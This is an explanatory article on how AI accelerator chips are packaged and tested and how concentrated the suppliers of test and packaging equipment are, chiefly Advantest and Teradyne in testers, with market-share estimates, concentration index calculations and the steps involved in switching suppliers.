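# Supplier concentration in AI chip test and packaging equipment

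## How an AI chip is packaged and tested

Supplier concentration in AI chip test and packaging equipment is the dependence of AI chip production on a few companies that make the machines for its last stages. An AI accelerator is a chip package built for AI computation, such as a GPU or a custom chip designed for a cloud company. It begins as circuits on a silicon wafer. Machines then thin the wafer, cut it, stack and bond the pieces, inspect them and test them. Several types of this late-stage equipment come from only one or two companies. The best-known case is automatic test equipment (ATE), or testers, which send signals into a chip and compare its response with that of a working chip. Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States make most testers.

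The late stages matter more than they used to because of a limit in lithography, the optical process that prints the circuits. One exposure covers at most 26 by 33 millimetres (Teradyne, 2026), so a designer who wants a larger processor has to join several dies (individual chips cut from a wafer) in one package. The industry calls this advanced packaging. One form is the CoWoS process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has two processor dies of the maximum size and places for eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time*. In February 2026, NVIDIA expected to begin production shipments in the second half of its fiscal year ending in January 2027. The next version, Rubin Ultra, has four dies and places for 16 stacks and should follow from the second half of 2027, according to heise online's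 *Kyber Rack*.

### From finished wafer to shipped module

An accelerator with two processor dies and eight memory stacks goes onto a tester several times before it ships. Engineers call each occasion a test insertion.

Wafer sort comes first, while the processor dies are still part of the wafer. A machine called a prober holds the wafer on a stage and brings the contacts of a die against the microscopic needles of a probe card. The tester applies electrical signals through the needles and compares the output with the expected data, as Advantest's *What Is ATE (Automated Test Equipment)?* describes. Many of the signals run through test circuits that the designers built into the die. These tests check for points in the circuit stuck at one value and for signals that arrive too late, two fault types named by Vineet Pancholi of the packaging company Amkor in Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Accelerator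 Testing Depends On DFT Innovations*. Dies that fail are not packaged, which saves the cost of packaging them.

A grinding machine then thins the wafer from the back, and a saw or laser dices it into separate dies. Both steps can crack the silicon, and wafer sort comes too early to catch the damage, so some chipmakers are adding a test of single dies after dicing. The main appeal of this test is better temperature control, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Singulated Die Test Ensures Stacked Die Quality As Power Density Rises*. A prober that holds one die can regulate its temperature more closely than a stage that holds a whole wafer, so chipmakers can test the die under final-test conditions before paying to package it.

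Meanwhile, memory makers build the eight HBM stacks. Each stack has DRAM dies, which store the data, on top of a base die that controls them. Vertical connections called through-silicon vias carry signals between the layers. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Accelerators Usher In New Era For IC Test*, the HBM4 standard limits the stack to 775 microns, about the thickness of one ordinary wafer. With sixteen DRAM dies and a base die, that leaves less than 46 microns per layer on average, including the joints.

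The memory makers test their chips before and after stacking them. Hurtarte (2025), in *Test Insertions and Test Challenges for AI-HPC in CoW[P]oS*, describes the sequence. They first stress the DRAM wafers, test them hot and cold, and repair faulty cells. They test the base wafer separately. A bonding machine then stacks the DRAM dies on the base wafer, and a memory tester checks the vias and connections, the memory cells and the speed. After these checks, a saw cuts the stacks apart. Hurtarte, who works for Teradyne, also lists a test of the individual stacks after cutting, which he marks as new. Stacking adds faults such as cracked vias and connections that barely work, according to Electronic Design's *When AI Meets HBM*.

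Testing is repeated because a single bad stack can mean scrapping the processors and the other seven stacks in the package. Israni (2026), in *Burn-In at an Inflection Point*, values such a module at $20,000 to $40,000 or more. If each stack has a 95 per cent chance of being good, Israni's illustrative figure, the chance that all eight are good is 0.95⁸, or 66 per cent, so about one package in three would contain a bad stack. If testing raises the figure for each stack to 99 per cent, all eight are good in 92 per cent of packages.

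In the CoWoS process, a bonding machine places the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a slice of silicon that contains the wiring between them. Tiny solder contacts called microbumps connect them to the interposer, and a filler in the gaps strengthens the joints. Another machine thins the interposer from below to expose its vias, and larger bumps are added to that side. The assembly is then cut out and mounted on a package substrate, which connects it to a circuit board. Inspection machines use light or X-rays before and after bonding to find misplaced dies, warping and badly formed bumps.

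An image of a bump does not prove that current flows through it. Daniel Simoncelli of Advantest told Semiconductor Engineering that the connections between processor and memory cannot be tested electrically until the processors are in the package. Teradyne proposes testing earlier, on the partly built module before it is attached to the substrate. According to Hurtarte's slides, this needs upgraded probers because the module is many times larger than a single die. Teradyne and Advantest both expect more test insertions of this kind, but their forecasts deserve some caution because both companies would sell more testers if the insertions were added. The economic argument for testing earlier does not depend on these forecasts, since more good parts are scrapped the later a fault is found.

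Final test is the first full test of the finished package. A handler, the counterpart of the prober for packaged chips, places the package in a socket, controls its temperature and sorts it by the result. The tester repeats many of the earlier checks, looks for damage from assembly and grades the chip by performance. Heat makes testing difficult. Pancholi gives a range of 300 to 2,000 watts per package, so the handler needs custom cooling heads, some of which use liquid. The memory is also hard to reach from outside once it sits beside the processor. A thorough test of even a small DRAM can take a couple of seconds, so manufacturers have to balance thoroughness against test time.

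During burn-in, special ovens or sockets run the chip at higher voltage and temperature than it will meet in use, so that chips with a hidden weakness fail in the factory instead of in their first months in a data centre. Manufacturers would like to do this on the wafer, before the expensive assembly, but powering a whole wafer at once takes more electricity than current equipment can supply. Israni gives the example of a wafer with 80 processor dies that each draw 350 watts. Together they need 28,000 watts, and present wafer-level equipment supplies about 3,500. That is enough for ten dies at a time, but a two-hour burn-in would then take 16 hours for the whole wafer. For now, manufacturers do most burn-in of large processors after packaging.

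System-level test puts the package on a board that resembles a real server board and runs real software on it. It finds faults that appear only when processor, memory and software work together at speed, including silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong answer without signalling an error. IBM engineer JohnDavid Lancaster told Semiconductor Engineering that the company runs AI workloads at this stage with voltage and temperature moved away from their normal values. Hurtarte places system-level test after burn-in, while Israni lists it before. A tester finds most defects faster, so manufacturers use system-level test for the rest. A module that passes is ready to ship to server makers.

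### The test cell

A tester works only as part of a test cell, which also contains the machine that moves the chips and the interface hardware that connects them to the tester. Advantest's *Our Technology In-Depth* describes the sequence for a packaged chip. Engineers first write a test program from the chip's design data. The handler then places the chips on the interface and brings them to the right temperature, the tester sends signals and grades the response, and the handler sorts the chips into pass and fail.

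| Part | What it does | Use for another chip design |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Supplies power and signals, measures the response | Yes, with suitable instrument modules |
| Prober | Positions a wafer under the probe card | Yes |
| Handler | Moves packages in and out of sockets, controls heat, sorts | Yes, with new fittings if the package size changes |
| Probe card | Touches the contacts of a die with fine needles | Rarely; usually made for one design |
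| Socket | Holds a package and touches its contacts | Only for packages with the same size and contact layout |
| Interface board (load board) | Carries signals between the tester and the socket | Rarely; usually made for one design |
| Test program | Sets the signals to send and the answers to expect | No, though engineers can reuse portions |

The expensive machines can thus be used for many different chips, while the parts nearest the chip are specific to it. Teradyne's *The Test Cell Ecosystem* notes that probe cards and load boards are becoming more complex and more costly. To move a tester from one accelerator to another, a factory first needs the right boards and program, and a spare tester without them adds no capacity. SoC testers are for logic chips such as GPUs, CPUs and custom AI chips, and memory testers are for DRAM, including HBM, so a shortage of one kind of tester cannot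 simply be filled with the other.

### Who does the work and who buys the testers

Most companies whose names appear on AI accelerators own no chip factories. NVIDIA designs its processors and contracts out the rest. Its annual report lists TSMC and Samsung as makers of its wafers, and SK hynix, Micron and Samsung as suppliers of memory. Foundries make wafers to other companies' designs. TSMC is a foundry that also owns the CoWoS process, so it can make the processor dies and join them to the memory. Outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs), such as ASE, Amkor and KYEC, package or test chips for others. Contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron then assemble and test NVIDIA's final products.

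Because so many companies are involved, it can be unclear who is responsible for a fault. A memory stack may pass its maker's tests but not work after assembly. The fault may be in the memory, the bonding or the interposer, and the company that assembled the package has only limited access to the memory to find out. This is another reason to test at each handover.

Foundries, OSATs, memory makers and chip designers all buy testers, but the company that chooses a tester often does not pay for it. Teradyne's *Annual Report to Shareholders 2025* (2026) distinguishes a specifying customer, typically a chip designer or a maker of electronic products, from a purchasing customer, which orders and receives the machine. An OSAT may therefore own testers that its client chose. In 2025, two specifying customers accounted for 12 and 10 per cent of Teradyne's revenue, and a separate direct buyer accounted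 for 19 per cent, part of which other companies had specified. Testers go largely to where chips are packaged. More than half of Advantest's sales in July to September 2026 went to Taiwan, according to *What Does Advantest Do?* (Sean, 2026), an investor-site article that draws on company figures.

Because of this split, a customer list based on who owns the testers would show foundries and OSATs, but a designer that owns no testers may decide whether to change supplier.

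### Why a concentrated supplier need not be a bottleneck

Duopoly, chokepoint and bottleneck describe different kinds of dependence on a machine. A duopoly is a market in which two companies make nearly all sales. A chokepoint is a product with so few suppliers that they or their governments can deny it to others. A bottleneck is the step whose capacity limits the output of the whole chain. Whether a step is a bottleneck depends on how much equipment is currently installed and how fast it works.

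Take a plant with two steps, packaging and testing. Packaging can finish 1,000 modules a week. The plant has ten testers, all from one company, and each can test 130 modules a week, or 1,300 in total. Leaving aside rejects, output is the smaller of the two capacities:

output = min(1,000, 1,300) = 1,000 modules a week.

A monopoly supplies the testers, but packaging limits the plant's output. Five more testers, from any supplier, would not increase it. If the tester supplier stopped selling, the plant would still produce 1,000 modules a week for as long as it could keep its existing machines in repair.

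If the plant expanded packaging to 1,500 modules a week, output would rise only to 1,300 because testing would become the bottleneck. A supplier could then hold output at that level by refusing to sell the plant more testers. A new chip can also make testing the bottleneck, even with no expansion and every machine working. If the chip takes twice as long to test, the ten testers can handle only 650 modules a week.

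A bottleneck can also arise in a competitive market. If the plant had bought five testers from five rival companies, it could test 650 modules of the original chip a week, fewer than it could package. It could fix this by ordering more testers, and it would have a choice of sellers.

Industry statements often don't distinguish the steps that must keep pace as output grows from the step that limits output now. SEMI's *Testing and Metrology Emerge as a New Front in the AI Race* (2026), a release from the trade association for chipmakers and their suppliers, argues that packaging, testing and measurement must keep pace with wafer production if the supply of AI chips is to grow. That is true of every production step, including those with spare capacity. Identifying the step that limits output now requires comparing each step's capacity with the number of chips that reach it.

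## Identifying the machines made by only one or two companies

To identify equipment with few suppliers, an analyst first lists the machines used between finished wafer and shipped module. For each machine, the analyst decides which products compete with it, looks up the sellers' market shares, and checks which sellers the chip designer has approved for the chip in question. Approvals matter because market shares cover many buyers, and a particular buyer may have only one approved seller even in a market with two strong ones.

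### Defining the market

Two machines belong in the same market if a buyer could use either for the same job. Competition authorities test a proposed market by imagining that one company sells every product in it and raises the price slightly, often by 5 per cent. If the increase would lose the company money because too many buyers would switch to a product outside the market, the market is too narrow and should include that product.

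Market shares can hide monopolies when the market is defined too broadly. Suppose a factory needs ten kinds of machine, each from a different monopolist, and spends the same amount on each. If all ten are counted as one market, each supplier has a 10 per cent share and the market looks competitive, yet the factory has no second source for any machine. Published statistics often use such broad categories. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, puts all assembly, test and packaging tools on one line of its main table of market shares. That line combines machines that cannot replace each other, such as wafer saws and testers, so it does not show how many companies make each kind.

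Defining the market as "GPU testers" would be too narrow. The V93000, Advantest's main SoC tester, handles GPUs, CPUs and custom AI chips, often in very similar configurations, according to Advantest's *Q1 FY2026 (Three months ended June 30th, 2026) Financial Briefing Q&A Summary* (2026). A factory that tests CPUs could move some of its machines to GPUs once it had the right boards and test program. The whole SoC category is probably a little too broad, because it includes testers for car chips and display drivers, and some of these machines may lack the power supplies that an accelerator needs.

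The market for SoC testers used in high-performance computing is probably the best one for measuring how much accelerator makers depend on Advantest. The company says its share of that market is higher than its share of all SoC testers, but gives no number. Its published share of all SoC testers is the closest substitute, and probably understates that dependence.

SoC and memory testers also overlap in what they can test. The base die at the bottom of an HBM stack is a logic chip. Teradyne (2026) said in its second-quarter results call that its Magnum memory testers can also test logic, so a memory maker can use one machine for both the base dies and the DRAM above them. An analyst who counted only SoC testers as equipment for logic chips would miss these machines.

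Most published market shares measure one year's sales by value, but factories use testers bought over many years. Advantest's share of sales rose from 36 per cent in 2017 to 58 per cent in 2023, according to Quartr's *Advantest (6857) Investor Update summary* (2026). The testers in use are therefore probably more evenly divided between makers than the latest sales. Current sales are the better guide for a buyer planning to expand, but a buyer that only wants to maintain its present output is better served by figures for installed machines.

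### The concentration index

The usual summary of a market's concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all sellers' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A monopoly has an index of 100², or 10,000. Two equal sellers give 50² + 50², or 5,000, and ten equal sellers give 1,000. Squaring the shares gives large sellers extra weight. Under US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800.

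An analyst can often tell that a market is above this threshold without knowing every seller's share. Advantest's *FY2025 (Period Ended March 31st, 2026)* (2026) estimates that the company made 66 per cent of SoC tester sales in 2025. That share alone contributes 66², or 4,356, to the index, more than twice the threshold. The remaining 34 per cent adds almost nothing if many tiny companies share it, and 34², or 1,156, if one company has it all. The index must therefore lie between 4,356 and 5,512.

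The same method works when only a combined share is available. If two companies together hold 85 per cent, the index is lowest when their shares are equal, at 42.5² + 42.5², or about 3,600.

The authorities chose the 1,800 threshold for judging mergers. It is a reasonable way to decide which machines to look at first, but the index doesn't measure how quickly a buyer could switch suppliers or whether the machine limits output.

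### Shares in the tester market

Advantest estimates that the SoC tester market grew about 68 per cent in 2025, to about $6.9 billion, and that its own share of that market rose about ten points. It estimates the memory tester market at about $2.1 billion and its share at around 60 per cent, down about two points. Its share of the two markets combined was about 65 per cent. The company claims a majority of the worldwide market for AI accelerator testers but gives no percentage.

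These figures are Advantest's estimates of its own market share. The nearest thing to an outside check is a June 2025 JPMorgan report, summarised by Investing.com in *AI growth brings new tests for semi-test duopoly* (2025), which estimated that Advantest and Teradyne together controlled more than 85 per cent of a $6 billion market. Subtracting Advantest's 65 per cent from this would not give a reliable share for Teradyne, because the two estimates use different market totals and probably different years. Advantest's figures imply that Teradyne had at most 34 per cent of SoC tester sales and about 40 per cent of memory tester sales in 2025.

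| Tester market | Date of figure | Estimate | Who estimates | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoC testers | 2025 | Advantest 66% | Company | 4,356 to 5,512 |
| Memory testers | 2025 | Advantest about 60% | Company | About 3,600 to 5,200 |
| All testers | June 2025 | Advantest and Teradyne together over 85% | Investment bank | At least about 3,600 |
| Testers for custom AI chips | June 2025 | Advantest 55%, Teradyne 45% | Investment bank | 5,050 |
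| Testers for Nvidia's AI GPUs | June 2025 | Advantest believed to be the only supplier | Investment bank | 10,000 if correct |

In June 2026, Yokoyama (2026), in the Japanese business magazine *Toyo Keizai*, also gave Advantest 65 per cent of the world market for test equipment. That figure matches the company's own estimate from two months earlier, so it may be a repeat of that estimate rather than independent evidence. Stronger evidence comes from Advantest's competitor Teradyne, whose management described its estimate of the market's size as consistent with Advantest's, according to StatementDog's page on Teradyne's second-quarter call (2026). This supports the estimate of total market size, but not either company's share of it.

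The companies' reported sales provide another rough check on Advantest's claimed market share. In January to March 2026, Advantest sold SoC testers worth 237.2 billion yen, or about $1.6 billion at the exchange rate it uses in its forecast, 150 yen to the dollar. Teradyne reported $843 million of SoC revenue for the following quarter. Advantest accounts for about 65 per cent of the combined total, close to the share it claims. However, the quarters differ, and the companies may count services differently.

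A single quarter is a poor basis for calculating a memory tester supplier's share of sales because the timing of deliveries can distort it, while a full year evens out most of the distortion. Advantest's memory tester sales fell from 57.4 billion yen in October to December 2025 to 36.8 billion in the next quarter, which the company attributed to deliveries it had already made in the earlier quarter. Teradyne's memory revenue stayed a little above $200 million in both quarters. Advantest's share of the two companies' combined sales therefore fell from about 65 per cent to about 55 per cent in three months, with no sign that customers had changed supplier.

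Memory is the more contested market, even over a year. Advantest expects its share may fall in 2026, partly because it has traditionally been weaker in testers for flash memory. Advantest and Teradyne both describe themselves as strong in HBM. In 2024 JPMorgan judged Advantest to be ahead there, but added that Teradyne had won back some of the market after qualifying in mid-2024 to test dies after stacking, with a machine that cuts HBM wafer test time by 40 per cent. Teradyne now speaks of its "leadership position in HBM and DRAM". This may be consistent with Advantest's 60 per cent share, which covers every kind of memory tester, but without a figure for HBM alone it is unclear which company leads there.

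Advantest thinks it could reach a share of more than 70 per cent in SoC testers, which would raise its contribution to the index to at least 4,900. Teradyne also expects to gain share over the next few years. Both can gain share of the whole tester market only if smaller sellers lose share. Otherwise, one company's gains in some kinds of tester would have to be offset by its losses in others.

### When a duopoly is a monopoly for one buyer

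Suppose two chip designers each need 50 testers, and one uses only Advantest machines while the other uses only Teradyne machines. Each supplier has half the market, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 5,000, but it is 10,000 when calculated for each designer separately. If one supplier stopped deliveries, one designer would lose its only source of new testers and the other would lose nothing, although the market shares wrongly suggest that each would lose half.

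JPMorgan estimated that Advantest and Teradyne were nearly equal in testers for custom AI chips in 2025, but believed that Advantest was the sole supplier of testers for Nvidia's AI GPUs. Nvidia, the largest buyer of GPU testing, thus appeared to have only one supplier, although the wider market had two large sellers. A company that uses both makers' testers can also depend on just one of them for a particular chip.

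There is evidence that the position has begun to change since JPMorgan's June 2025 report. In July 2025, UBS analysts thought Teradyne might become a second supplier of test tools for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, according to FMP's *Teradyne's Nvidia Test Win Could Fuel Hundreds of Millions in Revenue* (2025). They estimated spending on test tools for Nvidia's chips at about $1.75 billion that year, so even a tenth of it would be worth $175 million to Teradyne.

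Teradyne received its first production orders from a "merchant GPU" customer in early 2026. A merchant GPU is one that its designer sells to other companies, unlike the custom chips that cloud companies design for their own data centres. The financial news site MarketBeat quotes chief executive Greg Smith as calling them "multi-system production test orders", which suggests the customer ordered several machines for factory use rather than one to try out. Teradyne delivered the machines in the second quarter.

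Smith did not name the buyer in his opening remarks on the second-quarter call. The UBS forecast makes Nvidia a plausible candidate, but AMD also sells merchant GPUs. The evidence indicates that Teradyne has qualified for production at one merchant GPU company, but does not establish that the company is Nvidia. An inventory for late 2026 should therefore list Advantest as Nvidia's main supplier and Teradyne as a possible second one.

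Even a confirmed second supplier would start small. In March 2026, according to a post by AI Gossip (2026) on an investor site, Teradyne expected a single-digit share of merchant GPU testers in the second half of the year and saw a path to 30 per cent. On the call, Smith similarly expected Teradyne's share at a new dual-supplier customer to grow from zero to about 30 per cent. If a buyer that had only used Advantest gives Teradyne 5 per cent of its orders, its own index falls from 10,000 to 9,050. At 30 per cent, it would be 5,800. The index understates the buyer's protection early on, because even a small second supplier has shown that its machine works for at least one chip.

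In mid-2026, Teradyne said three large computing customers were at different stages of using two tester suppliers. One could already release a new chip on either supplier's machine, a second was moving additional chips to Teradyne, and a third had yet to begin production on Teradyne's testers. Advantest said in its *FY2025 (Period ended March 31, 2026) Financial Briefing Q&A Summary* (2026) that it was comfortable with its position at GPU customers, but it accepted that some might consider a second supplier to secure their supply. Each company has an interest in its own account, but they agree that large customers have a reason to look for two suppliers.

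Advantest says GPUs are the largest part of the accelerator tester market today and that custom chips could become as large or larger. If JPMorgan's nearly even split for custom chips still holds, growth in custom chips would reduce the share of accelerator production that relies on Advantest alone.

The analyst should first ask the chip designer which supplier it has approved. An outsourced test company may own testers from both makers, but that helps little if the designer has approved only one of them for its chip.

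### The other late-stage machines

For most other late-stage machines, it is easier to name the leading makers than to establish their market shares. Manufacturers that publish their own share choose how to define the market, and a narrow definition can make a strong competitor look like a near-monopolist. A machine with one or two well-known makers is therefore only a candidate for the list of concentrated tools until someone finds a dated, sourced share with a clear market definition.

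**Probers.** The Japanese companies Tokyo Electron and Tokyo Seimitsu are the leading makers of probers for volume production. Laboratories use slower models from a wider group of companies, and including those would make the market look more open than it is for a chip factory.

**Probe cards.** The three leading makers are FormFactor of the United States, Technoprobe of Italy and Micronics Japan, and there are many smaller ones, so the market is not a duopoly. Three equal companies with the whole market would give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 3,333, and smaller competitors would lower it. A particular accelerator can have fewer suppliers, because a probe card usually fits only one chip design. If the designer has approved cards from only one maker, the other two cannot supply any until they have made their own for that design and shown that they work.

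Handlers have more suppliers than testers do. Advantest, Cohu of the United States, and Hon Precision and Chroma of Taiwan all make them. Fewer suppliers make handlers that can manage the heat of accelerators, so the analyst should count only models with enough cooling.

Advantest, Teradyne and Chroma all sell equipment for **system-level test**, but company accounts are a poor source for their market shares. Teradyne's Integrated System Test segment, for example, had revenue of $67 million in the second quarter of 2026, and the company attributed the segment's growth to demand from makers of hard disk drives. The $67 million therefore comes largely from products other than system-level test equipment for AI accelerators.

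Disco of Japan is the best-known maker of grinders and dicing machines, but Tokyo Seimitsu also makes both. Grinders, blade saws and laser cutters need separate rows because each does something different, and a company can dominate one category but have several competitors in another.

**Thermocompression bonders** use heat and pressure to join the dies in an HBM stack. Hanmi of South Korea is the leading supplier, but ASMPT, Hanwha Semitech and SEMES make competing machines. Samsung owns SEMES, and a survey that leaves out SEMES's sales to Samsung overstates Hanmi's share across all HBM production. But because Samsung is SK hynix's main competitor, SEMES may not be a practical alternative for SK hynix. Supplier shares should therefore be calculated separately for each memory maker.

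**Hybrid bonders.** Hybrid bonding joins the copper contacts of two pieces of silicon directly, without solder bumps, so the connections can be much closer together. BESI of the Netherlands is the leading maker of machines that bond individual dies this way. Machines that join entire wafers are a separate market. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, an article for Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory, gives Austria's EV Group 83 per cent of wafer bonding and aligning tools and Germany's SUSS MicroTec 13 per cent. The concentration index is about 7,060, higher than for testers as a whole. These data are from about 2021 and do not cover BESI's position in bonding dies.

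Towa of Japan leads in moulding machines, which seal chips in protective resin. ASMPT and BESI also make them. Some machines press a mould onto resin already spread over the chips, while others push the resin into a closed mould. A supplier's share of all moulding machines may therefore be the wrong measure of concentration for a memory maker whose process needs one type.

| Machine | Leading makers | Latest share | Assessment |
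|---|---|---|---|
| SoC tester | Advantest, Teradyne | Advantest 66% (2025, company estimate) | Duopoly with a dominant leader |
| Memory tester | Advantest, Teradyne | Advantest about 60% (2025, company estimate) | Concentrated but more contested |
| Prober | Tokyo Electron, Tokyo Seimitsu | Unconfirmed | Possible duopoly |
| Probe card | FormFactor, Technoprobe, Micronics Japan | Unconfirmed | At least three large makers |
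| Handler | Advantest, Cohu, Hon Precision, Chroma | Unconfirmed | Several makers; fewer for very hot packages |
| System-level test | Advantest, Teradyne, Chroma | Unconfirmed | At least three makers |
| Grinder, dicing machine | Disco, Tokyo Seimitsu | Unconfirmed | Possible dominant leader |
| Thermocompression bonder for HBM | Hanmi, ASMPT, Hanwha Semitech, SEMES | Unconfirmed | Strong leader with several rivals |
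| Hybrid bonder for dies | BESI | Unconfirmed | Possible dominant leader |
| Wafer bonding and aligning tools | EV Group, SUSS MicroTec | EV Group 83%, SUSS 13% (about 2021) | Near-monopoly, on old data |
| Moulding machine | Towa, ASMPT, BESI | Unconfirmed | Strong leader; depends on the moulding method |

The evidence of concentration in 2025 is strongest for testers. The next markets to measure are probers, dicing and grinding equipment, and hybrid bonding equipment. Buyers of probe cards, handlers and system-level test equipment appear to have more choice than a duopoly would offer, at least before they commit to a design.

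One weakness of a table with one row per machine is that the same company can appear in several rows. Besides testers, Advantest sells handlers, system-level test equipment, device interfaces and the boards that connect testers to chips. It also has partnerships with three probe-card manufacturers. A fault or dispute at Advantest could affect all of these at once, but the index for each market doesn't reflect this connection. After filling in the rows, the analyst should sort the list again by supplier.

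### Company concentration and country concentration

Country shares are easier to find than company shares, and policy studies often use them to measure dependence. They indicate how much supply a country's government might be able to block, while company shares indicate how much a bankruptcy or a factory fire might remove.

Concentration by country and by company can differ widely. All the machines Lin examines that coat wafers with metal by electrochemical deposition come from two American companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research. The concentration index for these machines is 10,000 by country but could be as low as 5,000 by company. A buyer that lost one supplier might turn to the other, but a US export ban could stop both. The tester market is also a duopoly, but its two leading suppliers, Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States, have different home governments.

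For some tools, the published data give market share only by country. Lin reports that Singapore has 98 per cent of the market for integrated assembly tools, but that share could belong to one company or several. In wafer bonding, EV Group's 83 per cent of the market is enough to give Austria its large share, so a problem at the company would have much the same effect as a problem with the country.

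Khan and colleagues' figures for 2019 show how much a broad category can hide. They give these shares for all assembly, test and packaging tools:

| Country or region | Share of assembly, test and packaging tools, 2019 |
|---|---|
| Japan | 44% |
| United States | 23% |
| South Korea | 9% |
| China | 9% |
| Europe | 6% |
| Taiwan | 3% |
| Other | 7% |

With Europe counted as one country, the index is about 2,700, above the merger threshold but far below the tester market's index. The combined figure averages tools with very different suppliers. In the same study, China is strong in assembly and packaging tools but weak in testing tools, so its combined share of 9 per cent doesn't accurately reflect its position in either.

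Khan and colleagues assign each company to the country of its headquarters, but warn that this may not reflect where the company operates. Advantest, for example, counts as Japanese but relies on a contract manufacturer that is starting up a second factory in Southeast Asia. An earthquake or power failure there could delay testers listed as Japanese in the country table. An inventory therefore needs a separate column for where suppliers build their machines.

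A high market share does not always mean that a tool is hard to replace. Japan has 88 per cent of the market for wafer handlers, which move wafers between machines. But Lin notes that the technology is relatively simple and that companies in the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China also make them, so other producers might be able to expand. By contrast, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, so the company and country indexes for these machines are both 10,000.

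The country data are also old. Lin expected no dramatic changes when the Observatory replaced its figures from about 2021. That may hold for many tools, but Advantest's estimated share of SoC testers rose by about ten percentage points in 2025 alone. The older data are useful for finding tools that deserve attention, but deciding about a particular supplier requires its current share and the designer's list of approved machines.

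## Checking whether a chipmaker can change tester supplier

A chip designer with one approved tester supplier can add another. Moving the first chip takes 9 to 12 months if all goes well, according to Teradyne, but moving a large part of a designer's product range takes several years. Designers mostly add a supplier rather than replace one, because the factories that test the chips usually keep their old machines and buy some of their new ones from the second supplier.

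### The steps in a switch

Many of a test program's signal patterns come from the chip's design data, so software can translate them for another tester. Engineers have to rewrite the code that controls the tester's power supplies and instruments, because it works only on that machine. Designers keep much of this code in libraries that several chips share. In Teradyne's *TER Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Greg Smith said the first chip is the hardest because the customer has to qualify the machine and convert all of these libraries. Later chips can reuse the converted code.

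The interface boards that connect the chip to the tester have to fit the new tester's connectors and power supplies, so engineers need a new load board for final test and usually a new probe card for wafer sort. They also need copies for every test cell that will run the chip. Part of the old design can carry over, because the needles or socket contacts still have to touch the same points on the chip.

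**Correlation.** Engineers run the same chips on the old and new testers to check that both machines pass and fail the same chips and sort the passing ones into the same speed grades. Small differences matter because AI accelerators are expensive. Suppose the new tester wrongly fails one good package in 200. In a run of 100,000 good packages worth $30,000 each, the factory would reject 500, worth $15 million, unless a second test rescued them. Passing bad packages could cost more, since the faults would appear in a customer's data centre.

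**Qualification at each site.** Every foundry or OSAT that tests the chip has to install the new tester with a suitable prober or handler and show that the whole cell works. Teradyne's finance chief, Michelle Turner, said in April 2026 that customers postpone installing testers when other parts of the cell are missing. The lead time for the UltraFLEXplus, the company's main SoC tester, was then 12 to 16 weeks. Factories can order machines while correlation is still under way, so this lead time need not be added to the 9 to 12 months.

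Test engineers and technicians have to learn the new machine's software and maintenance. An April 2023 Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times said customers very rarely switched, partly because they would have to retrain staff and rethink other equipment or even whole production lines. A chip designer can shorten the retraining by choosing an OSAT that already runs both makers' testers for other clients.

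*The Chip Testing Bottleneck*, by the investment firm Wing VC, estimates that a test program represents 6 to 18 months of engineering work. It gives no source for this estimate, which covers the program alone, without boards, correlation or site approval. Teradyne's 9 to 12 months is a better guide to how long a switch takes because it runs from the supplier's first chance to compete to the start of volume production, and Teradyne has taken customers through the process.

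Teradyne's figure is its own estimate, and it benefits if switching sounds easy. The figure also covers only successful attempts. Twelve months is therefore the shortest time a buyer can safely assume for a first chip. Volume sales may come later still. Teradyne finished correlation at a second large cloud company around July 2026 but expects the resulting gain in market share in 2027.

Teradyne does not break its estimate down by step, and suppliers and chip designers rarely publish what the steps cost. A buyer has to build its own budget from engineers' time, boards for every site, the chips used for correlation and the hours testers are unavailable for production.

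### How the market came to have two main suppliers

In the 1970s, testers were the most expensive machines chip companies bought. A Fairchild Sentry VII cost more than $500,000, according to TechInsights' *Why Test is Outpacing WFE*. Fairchild's test group was the largest chip-equipment company in the world in 1979, and Teradyne was a few places lower in the top ten. Their competitors included LTX, Megatest, Hewlett-Packard and Takeda Riken, later renamed Advantest.

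For decades after that, spending on testers grew more slowly than spending on the machines that make wafers. Teradyne says test equipment had fallen to about 4 per cent of the industry's capital spending by 2023. A tester maker has to develop new instruments for each generation of chips however many machines it sells, so slow growth gave smaller companies a reason to merge.

| Year | Deal | What it removed from the market |
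|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Teradyne bought Megatest | An independent maker of logic and memory testers |
| 2004 | Credence bought NPTest, the successor to Fairchild's test group | An independent maker of logic testers |
| 2008 | Teradyne bought Nextest and Eagle Test | Two specialists, in memory testers and in testers for power and analogue chips |
| 2008 | LTX merged with Credence | One of the two smaller makers of SoC testers |
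| 2011 | Advantest bought Verigy | An independent maker of SoC testers, with the V93000 |
| 2018 | Cohu bought Xcerra, the renamed LTX-Credence | A competitor in handlers; Cohu did not have a large tester business of its own |

Cohu, which makes handlers and testers, now owns what remained of the 1979 market leader. Its tester business is much smaller than Advantest's or Teradyne's.

Advantest's purchase of Verigy did the most to shape the present market. Verigy was Hewlett-Packard's former tester business, which became part of Agilent in 1999 and a separate company in 2006. In November 2010, Verigy agreed to merge with LTX-Credence. Advantest then made a rival cash offer and won with a bid of about $1.1 billion. It completed the purchase in July 2011, after the US Department of Justice reviewed the deal and let it proceed.

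Advantest, Teradyne, Verigy and LTX-Credence were the four main tester companies before the contest for Verigy. Either deal would have reduced them to three. But LTX-Credence was the smallest, and merging with Verigy would have given it the V93000 and made it a substantial third supplier. Advantest's purchase of Verigy left LTX-Credence small and gave Advantest, whose main strength was in memory, a leading SoC tester.

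The merger accounts for only part of Advantest's present lead. Morningstar's *Advantest Corp* links the merger to a market share of more than 50 per cent, but according to Quartr, the company's share was only 36 per cent in 2017, six years later. The merger gave Advantest the machine that AI chip designers later chose, and most of the gain in share came when those designers began to buy testers in large numbers.

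### Whether changes in share mean that customers switched

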